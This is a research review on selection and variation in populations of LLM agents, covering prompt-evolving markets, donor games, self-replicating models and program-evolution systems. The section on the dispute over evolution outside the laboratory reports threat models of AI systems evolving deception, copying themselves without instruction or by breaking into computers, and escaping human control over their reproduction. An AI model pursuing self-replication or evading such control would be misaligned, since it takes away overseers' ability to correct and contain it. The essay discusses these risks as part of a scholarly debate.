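Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, started with agents that were much more alike. As in their earlier grid experiment, the agents began without personas or memories, moved around a grid, sent messages to their neighbours and rewrote a short memory at every step. This time the grid had a bar in the middle. All twenty agents ran on GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The prompt set no task and offered no points. The bar was comfortable when fewer than 12 agents were present, and the prompt told agents inside whether it was comfortable.

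Most agents headed for the bar without being told to. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents in the bar stayed put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. For agents outside, the figures were 39.0% and 81.2%.

Several things can make these agents differ. They start with different names and random positions, and sampling noise then leads even similar agents to send different messages and make different moves. Position and memory preserve these differences. For example, an agent that reaches the bar early gets different feedback from one that is still outside. Takata and colleagues found that agents' memories remained more individual than their messages, which fell into three clusters according to the situation. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different times.

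Some agents stayed outside until the end, and one, Agent 18, repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. Takata and colleagues interpret this behavior as a social role that emerged from interaction, but it might also be a lasting effect of the agent's position. Agents that had spent longer in the bar were less likely to leave when it filled up, but recent arrivals may have been nearer the edge. Moving an agent with its memory intact, or erasing its memory without moving it, would show whether memory or position keeps it in its role. This matters to an operator copying Agent 18, because the copy could inherit its memory but might start somewhere else.

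The story also affected how the agents behaved. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents mostly went in one by one, without gathering outside first. The model's associations with a word can draw agents together even when the task rewards them for spreading out.

### Five copies on a public network

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents from which Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas, is a harder test of whether copies stay different, because agents there constantly read text by strangers. Most of its agents differ in model, prompt and memory at once. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) separated some of these influences by running thirteen of their own agents on the network for a week, with about 400 sessions each (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*).

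Five of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their personality file, which the software loads at the start of each session. The average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9.3 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261.5 words for one designed to explain things. Across five agents that used the default file but ran on different models, the average ranged from 91.9 words for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 215.9 for Claude Opus 4.7.

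A week on the network clearly did not make the five Gemini copies write alike. But their personality files were deliberately extreme, and each session started with an instruction to follow the file. That instruction probably gave their own prompts a large weight s in the weighted average at the start of this section.

Each setting had only one agent, so chance could explain the smaller differences, such as the one between the default agent's 91.9 words and the 84.3 words of an agent with a supportive personality. Each agent kept its earlier sessions in its context, so a chance difference in the first few posts could have influenced the rest of the week. Running several agents with the same file would show how much they differ by chance alone. Running others that never read the network would show whether reading it made the copies more alike.

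## What happens when selection acts on copies of one model?

The five Gemini copies on Moltbook kept their differences for a week, but those differences didn't affect which agents survived, because nobody deleted the less popular agents or copied the others. Pilgrim and colleagues included selection in their simulated market. Agents that lost too much money went bankrupt, and altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced them.

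### The market experiment

The twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in each run differed only in the wording of their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the copies received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed every round. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so a copy could work through the multiplication only by writing the steps in its reply.

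Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost it 500. In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. The software removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. It then picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt for a new agent.

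The model that rewrote the agents' prompts was told to vary them and could add or remove constraints, but its instructions did not mention the market. The agents didn't know the payment rules either and got no feedback, so neither they nor the model could plan for profit.

The neutral control had no money. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and chose the parents of the new agents at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with the same ten sets of problems in all three conditions. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

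| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The populations in the two markets diverged so much that every token-market run ended with lower accuracy and token use than every accuracy-market run. Late prompts in the accuracy market included the instruction "Double-check your calculations", while late prompts in the token market included orders such as "Do not write a single word". Agents that obeyed such an order saved tokens but had to guess at products of nine or ten digits. The token market did not reward or punish accuracy, which fell only because it is correlated with token use.

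The payment rules also determined how long the selection pressure lasted. In the accuracy market, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost a net 400 for a wrong one, so it broke even at 80% accuracy and was fairly safe above that. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent in the first round lost 209 units, a rate that would bankrupt it in its fifth round. The average agent in the last round still lost 60 units, which would bankrupt it in its seventeenth, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

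### How much of the change came from selection?

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral control, where no agent gained anything by being right. The p-value for this rise is 0.039 on its own and 0.117 after correction for the paper's twelve tests, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't count it as significant. They don't rule out that Claude tends to rewrite prompts in a way that makes agents work more carefully, and ten runs are too few to settle the question.

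If that tendency is real, selection in the token market overcame it. Accuracy there ended 57 points below the neutral control, about twice the fall from 37% to 10%. In the accuracy market, the tendency and selection would have worked in the same direction. Final accuracy was 27 points higher than in the control (p = 0.041). Token use was 60 tokens higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.212), so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute it to selection.

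The control probably exaggerates how much rewriting contributed in the accuracy market, because more rewriting took place in the control. About 48 new agents entered each control run in time to answer a problem, compared with about 19 in each accuracy-market run. Each run had twenty places, so the average prompt at the end was about 2.4 rewrites away from its founder in the control and about 0.9 in the accuracy market. If each rewrite adds the same amount to accuracy on average, the control's 29-point gain implies that rewriting added about 11 points in the accuracy market. Selection would then account for most of that market's 57-point rise. The token market had nearly the same turnover as the control, so comparing those two is fairer.

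The number of surviving lineages also depends on turnover. Under a standard approximation for random survival, 48 replacements among twenty agents would leave about 6 founding lineages, close to the 6.7 in the control. In the token market, about as many replacements left an average of 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from one founder. The accuracy market ended with 5.1 lineages, whereas 19 random replacements would have left about 11. Selection therefore removed lineages in both markets, but it removed more in the token market. This is perhaps because prompts in several lineages could come to ask for written working, which made their agents right most of the time, whereas a terser prompt always had an advantage.

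### What the market shows about prompts

Rewording a two-sentence prompt produced enough heritable variation for selection to change a population greatly within 25 rounds. Personas in some earlier experiments differed much more in character but had smaller effects. One likely reason is that a few words in the two-sentence prompts controlled whether an agent wrote out its working, which strongly affected accuracy and cost.

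The amount of variation also depends on how prompts are rewritten. In a pilot, Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Their instruction let the model change what a prompt asked for as well as its wording. An operator who asked the model only to reword prompts would probably get less variation.

Sampling noise affected which agents survived, but the experiment didn't measure it separately. In the accuracy market, three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. That happens to 25% of agents that are right 37% of the time (0.63³) and to 0.1% of agents that are right 90% of the time. The starting balance therefore gave each agent several tries, so a good prompt didn't disappear after one unlucky answer. The choice of parents was less protected from luck, because an agent that was right in its only round had the same profit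 per round, 100, as an agent that had been right 25 times.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not report heritability, but they published their prompts and transcripts, which other researchers could use to estimate it. Those researchers would need to run the agents again on a common set of problems to get equally reliable averages. Another set of runs, in which new agents receive exact copies of their parents' prompts, would show how far selection among the twenty founders can go without further rewriting.

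The results can't be extended to memory or fine-tuning, because all agents had the same weights and none kept notes. If agents had a memory store and learned their earnings after each round, one in the accuracy market might work out that it should check its calculations, and accuracy could rise without any bankruptcies. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, for which writing out the steps is unusually helpful.

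### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the agents knew they were competing. Twelve copies of one model played a donor game. In each of twelve rounds, the software paired the agents and made one of each pair a donor. The donor chose how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. The group ends up with the most resources if everyone gives generously, but a donor loses whatever it gives. An agent therefore does better by giving little, unless others give less to stingy agents. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had done.

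Before the first game, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which it then saw whenever it had to donate. The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own modified version. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that are now old.

The agents in the first generation had the same weights and, apart from their names, the same prompts. Their strategies differed because the model generated them at a temperature of 0.8. The software saved these strategies and showed them to later agents, which made the sampling noise heritable. New agents read the strategies of all six survivors, so they had no single parent, unlike the agents in the arithmetic market.

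Donations changed very differently across the three models. In each model's best run, the average share that donors gave rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Between one randomly chosen strategy from the first generation and one from the tenth, the starting donation rose from 40% to 62% for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. The tenth-generation Claude strategy was also much more complicated. One of its rules applied only near the end of the game and could never take effect, because agents did not know how many rounds were left.

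Even copies of Claude became cooperative in only three of five runs. First-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs to start above some threshold to become cooperative. That may be right, but with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two failed runs would have the lowest starting donations by luck.

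When donors could also spend resources to reduce a recipient's, the models diverged further. The Claude groups ended up with more resources on average, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and made their groups much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes's experiment did not separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how the models rewrite strategies. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. There is also some evidence of selection, since the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. The experiment had no neutral control, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias.

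Agents also read in the prompt that the best-performing half would survive, and new agents saw the scores of the strategies they were revising, so some of the improvement may come from the model's reasoning about what would work. Pilgrim and colleagues removed that possibility by hiding the payment rule, but this also makes their market less like markets where agents or their owners can see the results.

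### Models that train their successors

In both experiments, software outside the agents copied the text that new agents inherited. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes language models that generate the instructions for building their own offspring. Most were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each offspring was trained from scratch, so it did not share its parent's weights.

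A program that Hintze calls the box gives a model a fixed phrase and samples the text that follows. This text is the model's genome. The box runs it as a computer program, which sets up a new network and trains that network to reproduce the same text. The box then samples from the new model, and the cycle repeats. If a token is sampled incorrectly, the next model trains on the altered genome, so sampling errors become mutations that offspring can inherit.

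The first ancestor copied itself well. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 genomes sampled were exact copies. But all the errors were fatal, because almost any random change breaks a program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, and followed a mutation that changed "ever" to "evs." in one of them. All 20 of the mutant's offspring carried the mutation.

To give selection useful variation to act on, Hintze moved the training settings into 48 short lines that could fail without stopping the program, and started with an ancestor that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each model in a population of 100 got the same amount of computation and used what was left after training to produce offspring, so a model left more descendants if it needed less computation to train or copied itself accurately. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were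 exact copies. Two mutations caused most of the improvement, one by making the network slightly wider and the other by making it learn faster. Every viable model in the last generation had both.

An earlier version selected models only for using few resources in training. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Like the token market, this version rewarded low resource use without checking whether the product worked.

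### What adapted and what drifted

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer, each with different material in its genome. At each step, the best of a few offspring replaced the parent.

| Material in the genome | What selection favoured | What adapted | What drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story | Accurate and cheap copying | Cost of a copy fell more than 20,000-fold | The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and changed in meaning |
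| 100 questions with answers | Accurate and cheap copying | Nothing | 26 of the 100 lines changed in 300 steps, after which the model answered 84 questions |
| Rules for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones | Score on the block task | Score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps | Copies became twice as expensive, and the mutation code lost three of its twelve letters |

Selection preserved or improved only what affected survival. In the first lineage, shortening the story made it easier to copy, so the shortening was not entirely neutral, but no one had selected for the story's meaning. The block lineage could improve quickly because its program confined most changes to the 64 letters of the genome that held the rules. Similarly, if an operator chooses which agents to keep by their sales, a paragraph about privacy in their prompts could gradually lose its content through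 rewriting unless something checks for it.

Hintze then treated the weights themselves as the genome. Each model generated a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The models that still worked handled 57% to 60% of the falling blocks correctly on average, up from 50% for the ancestor. At the highest rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it. Twelve others survived because their models stopped mutating. In nearly all their working models, two wrong characters had turned the line that changes the weights into a comment, so their offspring were perfect copies and evolution stopped.

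The agents in the arithmetic market could not escape this way because the researchers' software rewrote every new prompt. When an operator copies good prompts word for word, the resulting population is more like the frozen ones.

A last test used a real pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the parent. A new network with random weights learned from 2 billion tokens of text that the parent generated. The new model inherited the genome almost intact, but on a set of benchmarks it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Training it took about two days on a rented high-end graphics processor. Breeding a large population this way would be slow and expensive, and each generation would probably lose more knowledge.

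All the agents in the arithmetic market had identical weights, but the population still evolved because their prompts varied and passed to new agents. Hintze concludes that a model that copies its own weight file can reproduce but can't evolve, since the copy is exact, but this is true only of the weights.

### The dispute over evolution outside the laboratory

In these experiments, researchers arranged for agents to vary, inherit and compete. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, started a debate about whether this will happen without such arrangements. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Hendrycks argues that AI systems outside experiments will eventually meet the conditions for selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes him to mean that competition between AI companies already amounts to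 Darwinian selection.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels address this question in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has in very simple digital systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them in Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

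The three researchers doubt that breeding will stay under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not help the animals escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Any imperfect attempt to limit reproduction also favours the variants that get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore recommend complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

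Boudry answered in PNAS in July 2026 with a letter that condensed his essay. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. But he thinks present systems are domesticated, because companies, customers and regulators mostly favour helpful and obedient models, which selects against selfishness. He adds that chess programs have become far better than any human player after decades of selection for skill, and are no harder to control.

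Much of the disagreement is about cases where many people do the selecting. With open weights and shared agent templates, anyone can copy an agent, alter it and pass it on. In the original paper, the three researchers wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of independent breeders shaped without a central plan. If some people breed agents for fraud or for holding users' attention, he says, the harm still comes from human intentions. He also expects people's varied demands to make agents less likely to all evolve in one dangerous direction.

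The two sides also disagree about how close current research comes to an ecosystem. The original paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves and produce descendants. Boudry replies that the agents reproduce according to their scores on programming tests that people chose, so he regards the process as an unusually inventive form of breeding.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can see only how a complex system behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argue that deception could give AI systems leverage over people and help those systems reproduce. As evidence that the danger may be near, they cite experiments in which AI agents copied themselves without an explicit instruction or by breaking into other computers. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution",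 but say it would allow a transition to uncontrolled evolution. They want regulation before the evidence is conclusive because they think the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He objects that extreme precaution ignores a technology's benefits, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also doubts that feral systems would end civilisation, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and arms races between attackers and defenders seldom end in permanent victory. This is limited reassurance, since an arms race can do great damage without eliminating either side.

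The arithmetic market supports part of each position. People set the payment rules and software controlled all reproduction, so the agents were domesticated by Boudry's definition. Changing the rules would probably have changed the outcome. But nobody wanted agents that were wrong 90% of the time, and no agent was pursuing its own interest. The harm came from a correlation that the payment rule didn't account for, and an operator who watched only the costs would have thought the breeding had succeeded. This fits the warning that controlled breeding can go wrong, but it doesn't show that agents would escape control, since they had no opportunity to do so in the experiment.

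### Which of the conditions do deployed agents meet?

Vallinder and Hughes think deployed agents meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Agents vary because they have different models and prompts. They pass information to later models and to one another. Users and developers keep the agents that do their tasks well.

Boudry agrees that breeding by humans can satisfy Lewontin's conditions just as blind evolution can. He objects that the conditions don't specify who controls reproduction, which he thinks determines whether selfish traits will spread. An operator who copies the shop's best-rated agents puts the population under selection, but the agents can't spread by evading her. By this standard, developers' models and customers' agents may already be evolving without being dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears.

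He is less consistent about models in use. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. In effect, this denies differential reproduction, at least for deception. Yet in the earlier essay he argues that deception is a disadvantage because companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later versions. If so, reproduction does depend on deception, at least when somebody notices it. Such selection favours honest models, but it would not remove a model whose deception went undetected, which is close to the concern about tests in the reply by Müller and colleagues.

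According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers think further developments, particularly in AI agents, may soon produce systems that meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution. They see variation and easy copying in today's open models and agent templates, and selection by many different users. They think reproduction that continues without human control is still missing, at least on a significant scale. So the two sides disagree less about Lewontin's three conditions than about how soon people might lose control of the second, differential reproduction.

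Hintze sets a stricter test, because he is asking whether language models could count as alive. The model itself must reproduce, and its offspring must inherit variation. He gives the example of a bus timetable that a computer improves by repeated selection but that can't copy itself. The agents in the arithmetic market can't copy themselves either, but they still evolved. Selection can therefore change a population without self-replication, although self-replication matters for whether anyone can stop the process.

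A person could check a particular deployment instead of arguing about AI systems in general. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose looking for five properties:

- the system can create new agents by itself
- prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later agents
- something alters them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- rewards, tests, user engagement or market performance determine which variants continue
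- the agents can reach outside resources, such as web browsers and cloud servers

The arithmetic market clearly had the middle three properties. Its software also created agents without a person approving each one, but the agents could not start this process themselves, and their only tool was for submitting an answer. A company that automatically rewrites its sales agents' prompts and keeps the versions that sell most would have the same three properties, and its agents would probably have more access to other systems.

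Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, adapters and merged models. Their letter and the reply by Müller and colleagues contain no data on how often deployed agents inherit anything or which variants their operators keep. Lineage records would let a researcher count the copies made of each prompt and test whether that number was related to the prompt's performance.

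## Can a population of copies keep producing new variation?

Selection among exact copies uses up the variation it depends on, so a population can keep changing only if new variants appear. In most of the token-market runs, only one founding lineage was left after 25 rounds, and from then on new variants could come only from rewritten prompts.

In a population of copies, a model usually produces the new variants. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the procedure shared by systems that evolve computer programs. The software picks a parent program, and a model reads it and proposes an edit (a mutation), or reads several parents and combines their ideas (a crossover). The software then runs and scores the new program and starts again. Older evolutionary algorithms changed programs at random, which usually breaks them, as Hintze found with his self-replicating models. A language model's edits mostly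 make sense, but if one model writes them all, its tendencies affect every lineage.

### A bias shared by every lineage

Suppose each rewrite moves a trait z, such as how cautious a prompt is, part of the way towards a level z* that the rewriting model favours, and also adds a random change m:

z′ = z + k(z* − z) + m

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. If every agent leaves one rewritten copy and the random changes have variance V_M, the between-agent variance in the next generation is

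V_B′ = (1 − k)²V_B + V_M.

With no pull (k = 0), the variance between lineages, V_B, grows by V_M each generation. With k = 0.2 and V_M = 1, V_B levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, and every lineage eventually fluctuates around z*, wherever it started.

Selection can hold a population only a limited distance from z*. If the chosen parents are always 1 point above the population's average and k is 0.2, the average stops rising when it is 4 points above z*. The parents are then 5 points above z*, and rewriting removes a fifth of that distance, which cancels the 1 point gained through selection.

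A pull of this kind may have caused the rise in accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control. Their experiment was too short to show where the pull would lead, because the average prompt at the end was only 2.4 rewrites from its founder. At that rate, fifty rewrites would take about 500 rounds.

### Three hundred mutations without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) followed single lineages for much longer. Their programs steered an agent around a grid, using a small language with conditions, loops, moves and sensors, such as one that detected a wall to the left. At each step, a model received the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction to change the program. If the result was invalid, the software sent it back for repair up to five times and then tried a second model. The software accepted every valid program, however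 well it performed, until the lineage contained 300 mutations.

Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and program skeletons each chain visited. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but leaves out details such as the direction of a turn. For comparison, they ran chains with an operator that replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with randomly generated code. This operator is standard in genetic programming, the older field of evolving programs.

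The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at a temperature of 1, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. Of the 150 chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 different programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. In most chains, nearly all the new forms appeared in the first 50 to 100 steps.

Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program. The table shows averages per chain. The last row shows the random operator's averages over all three starting programs.

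| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (random operator) | about 270 | about 143 |

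The comparison with the random operator is not entirely fair, because that operator can replace a large part of the program at once, while three of the instructions ask for small changes. A model that follows such an instruction will keep the program's skeleton. But small steps don't explain why the chains visited so few programs. If a program has ten places with three options each, there are 59,049 programs with the same skeleton. A chain of 300 mutations, each changing one place at random, would visit about 280 of them. The model's chains visited about 50 because the model kept making the same edits.

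Many chains went back and forth between two programs. The model's input contained only the current program, so nothing in it showed that an edit was undoing the previous one. If each of two programs leads to the other with probability 0.99, a chain that reaches one of them will alternate between them for about 100 steps on average.

The counts measure variety within each chain, so they don't yet show that separate lineages converge on the same forms. With the "small mutation" instruction, chains averaged 1.7 skeletons, including the starting program's, so at least three in ten never left the skeleton they started with and can't have converged on anything. A population of such lineages would keep the structural differences between its founders but produce no new ones.

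An experiment that Gurkan and colleagues cite gives better evidence that separate runs end with similar results. Hintze and two other researchers had models repeatedly turn text into pictures and pictures back into text. Across 700 separate runs, the results converged on 12 visual motifs.

The choice of model mattered as much as the instruction. In a third experiment, seven models ran one chain with each of the four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, whereas GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the random operator. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also produced more variety with reasoning than without it. Repetition is therefore common but not inevitable. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each combination had only one chain.

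The small language may also exaggerate the effect, because it offers few ways to write a program. Two programs with the same skeleton can also behave very differently, for instance when one turns towards a hazard and the other turns away.

### Retold stories and recycled text

In an earlier experiment, described in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) passed a story along one chain of 50 agents, each of which rewrote the version it received. The story went through long periods without change, broken by bursts of revision. Between generations 14 and 41 it stayed within a narrow range, which the researchers interpret as a possible attractor, a form towards which stories tend to change. The word "magic" survived almost throughout, while "learn" soon disappeared. A single chain can't show whether other stories would have reached the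 same form.

Perez and colleagues also ran groups of ten agents for ten generations, five times in each condition. The stories in a group became more alike over time, fastest when every agent read all the others' stories and slowest when the agents formed a circle and read only their neighbours'. This did not happen when the agents were told to make the new story as different as possible. The stories changed in much the same way whether half or all of the agents in a group had a creative persona. The researchers call all these results preliminary.

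Variety can also disappear when the model has no favourite forms at all. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a simple kind of model that chooses each word according to what followed the last few words in a collection of texts. In every generation, the model generates new text, which replaces some or all of the collection, and a new model learns from the result. If a word has frequency p, the probability that it is missing from a batch of M generated words is

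(1 − p)^M.

A word that makes up one in a thousand words in a collection of text has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 1,000 words drawn from it, but only about a 0.005% chance with a batch of 10,000. A missing word is permanently lost if the batch replaces the whole collection, but it can survive in any old text that remains.

Riis proves that the frequencies of single words change exactly as gene frequencies do under drift. Rare phrases are lost even more easily than rare words. Without them, the model has to choose each word based on a shorter stretch of the preceding text, so its writing becomes more generic.

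The same formula applies to agents. If the shop's owner picks the parents of twenty new agents at random, and can pick any agent more than once, a phrase in only one of the twenty current prompts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of disappearing in one round. A larger population reduces this kind of loss but does not reduce the bias of the model that rewrites the prompts, because that bias acts on each prompt separately.

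In Riis's model, the effect of selection on variety depends on the rule for publishing text. If the collection accepts whatever the models typically produce, it ends up containing only patterns that a model with a short memory can reproduce. If the rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty that such a model can't achieve, longer patterns survive. But a filter can also reduce variety. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favoured continuations that let the model keep using its full memory, which protected some longer patterns but made the text more repetitive. The proofs cover only these simple models, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

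### Separate groups and different mutators

One way to keep a population varied is to divide it into groups, usually called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search algorithms, new programs stay on their parent's island. At regular intervals, a fixed share of the best programs on each island moves to the neighbouring islands, and a program that has moved once can't move again. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) keeps each island's best program on that island, so that the islands don't all end up with the same best programs.

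Splitting a population into isolated groups, or islands, prevents one lineage from taking over everywhere. If Pilgrim and colleagues had split their token market into four islands of five agents, at least four founding lineages would have survived. But if the same model rewrites the prompts on every island, all four groups still tend towards z*.

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer memory. They tested islands with one model mutating the programs and with several. The software sorted programs into a grid by how much of the memory they touched and by a combined measure of their length and survival time, and it kept the best program in each cell.

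In one condition, a single group used about 250 calls to a model per round. In the other two, four groups used 62 calls each per round and exchanged their best programs after every round. The four groups all used the same model in one of these conditions and four different models in the other (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The table shows the share of cells filled at the end and the sum of the scores of the programs in them.

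| Condition | Cells filled | Summed score |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four groups, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four groups, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Dividing the work among four groups with the same model raised the summed score but not the variety of programs, while giving the groups different models raised both. Exchanges between groups also added more variety when the models differed. The best program from another group filled a cell that the receiving group had left empty 9% to 35% of the time if the two groups used the same model, and 42% to 48% of the time if they used different models. Even with one model, the groups might have stayed more varied if they had exchanged programs less often.

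The result for variety is more reliable than the one for scores. A program's score depends on its opponents, which may have differed between conditions. The paper also contradicts itself on scores, because a caption lists the groups with the same model as having the highest summed score and the table does not. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only one game, and they work for Gensyn, which develops the network software they used.

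An operator can use this remedy without changing the agents' weights. The shop's agents could all run on one model while several other models take turns rewriting the agents' prompts. Lange and colleagues had their software learn which models' edits improved solutions most and use those models more often. This produced better solutions than a single model did, but their paper calls the advantage over a fixed mix of models slight in one place and significant in another.

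An easier option is to change the instruction. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiments, asking for "exploratory modifications" instead of "minor but meaningful" ones increased the number of skeletons from 6 to 140. They found that similar wordings could give very different results, so they suggest testing an instruction in a chain without selection before using it. Lange and colleagues also vary the task by asking the model for a small edit, a complete rewrite or a combination of two programs. Each kind of request may tend to produce certain results, so mixing them should make a lineage less likely to get stuck repeating the same ones.

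### Archives and rules that favour novelty

An archive, such as the grid in the Core War experiment, saves variants that the current competition would eliminate. A similar grid for refund letters, with length on one axis and generosity on the other, would keep the best short, strict letter even if customers currently preferred long, generous ones. The system in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) instead saves every valid program regardless of its score. When it prompts a model to change one, it also shows the model two contrasting programs from elsewhere in the archive.

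Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used an archive to evolve programming agents that rewrite their own code. The agents all ran on the same frozen model while doing so. Every agent that could still edit code entered the archive and kept some chance of becoming a parent. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a standard programming test, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost that line of descent.

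A version without an archive did worse, but it always modified its most recent agent, even if the last change had done harm. It therefore lacked both a store of old variants and any choice of which agent to modify. A version that always modified the best agent so far would have been a better test of the archive.

Lange and colleagues made that comparison on a problem about fitting 26 circles into a square. Always modifying the best program worked well at first, but progress soon stopped. Their own method gives each program a weight

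w = s/(1 + N)

where s is between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score, and N is the number of offspring it already has. The software picks parents in proportion to their weights. A program with s = 0.9 and eight offspring has a weight of 0.1, while an average one with s = 0.5 and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so the software is five times as likely to pick the average one. With this method, the solutions continued to improve.

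They also blocked near-copies. The software compares the embedding of each new program with those of the programs on its island, and if any similarity exceeds 0.95, a model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This improved the results considerably, though most of the benefit came from comparing embeddings alone. The model's check could matter more for prompts, where changing "always" to "never" hardly affects the embedding but reverses the behaviour. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that redundant candidates cost more in these systems than in older ones, because generating and testing each one takes expensive computing time.

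All these comparisons measured the quality of the best solution, so they don't show whether the populations stayed varied. An archive that never deletes anything can't become less varied, even if the model generating the mutations has stopped producing anything new. To find out whether new variation is still appearing, an operator would have to count the new types in each round.

### Does more variety give better results?

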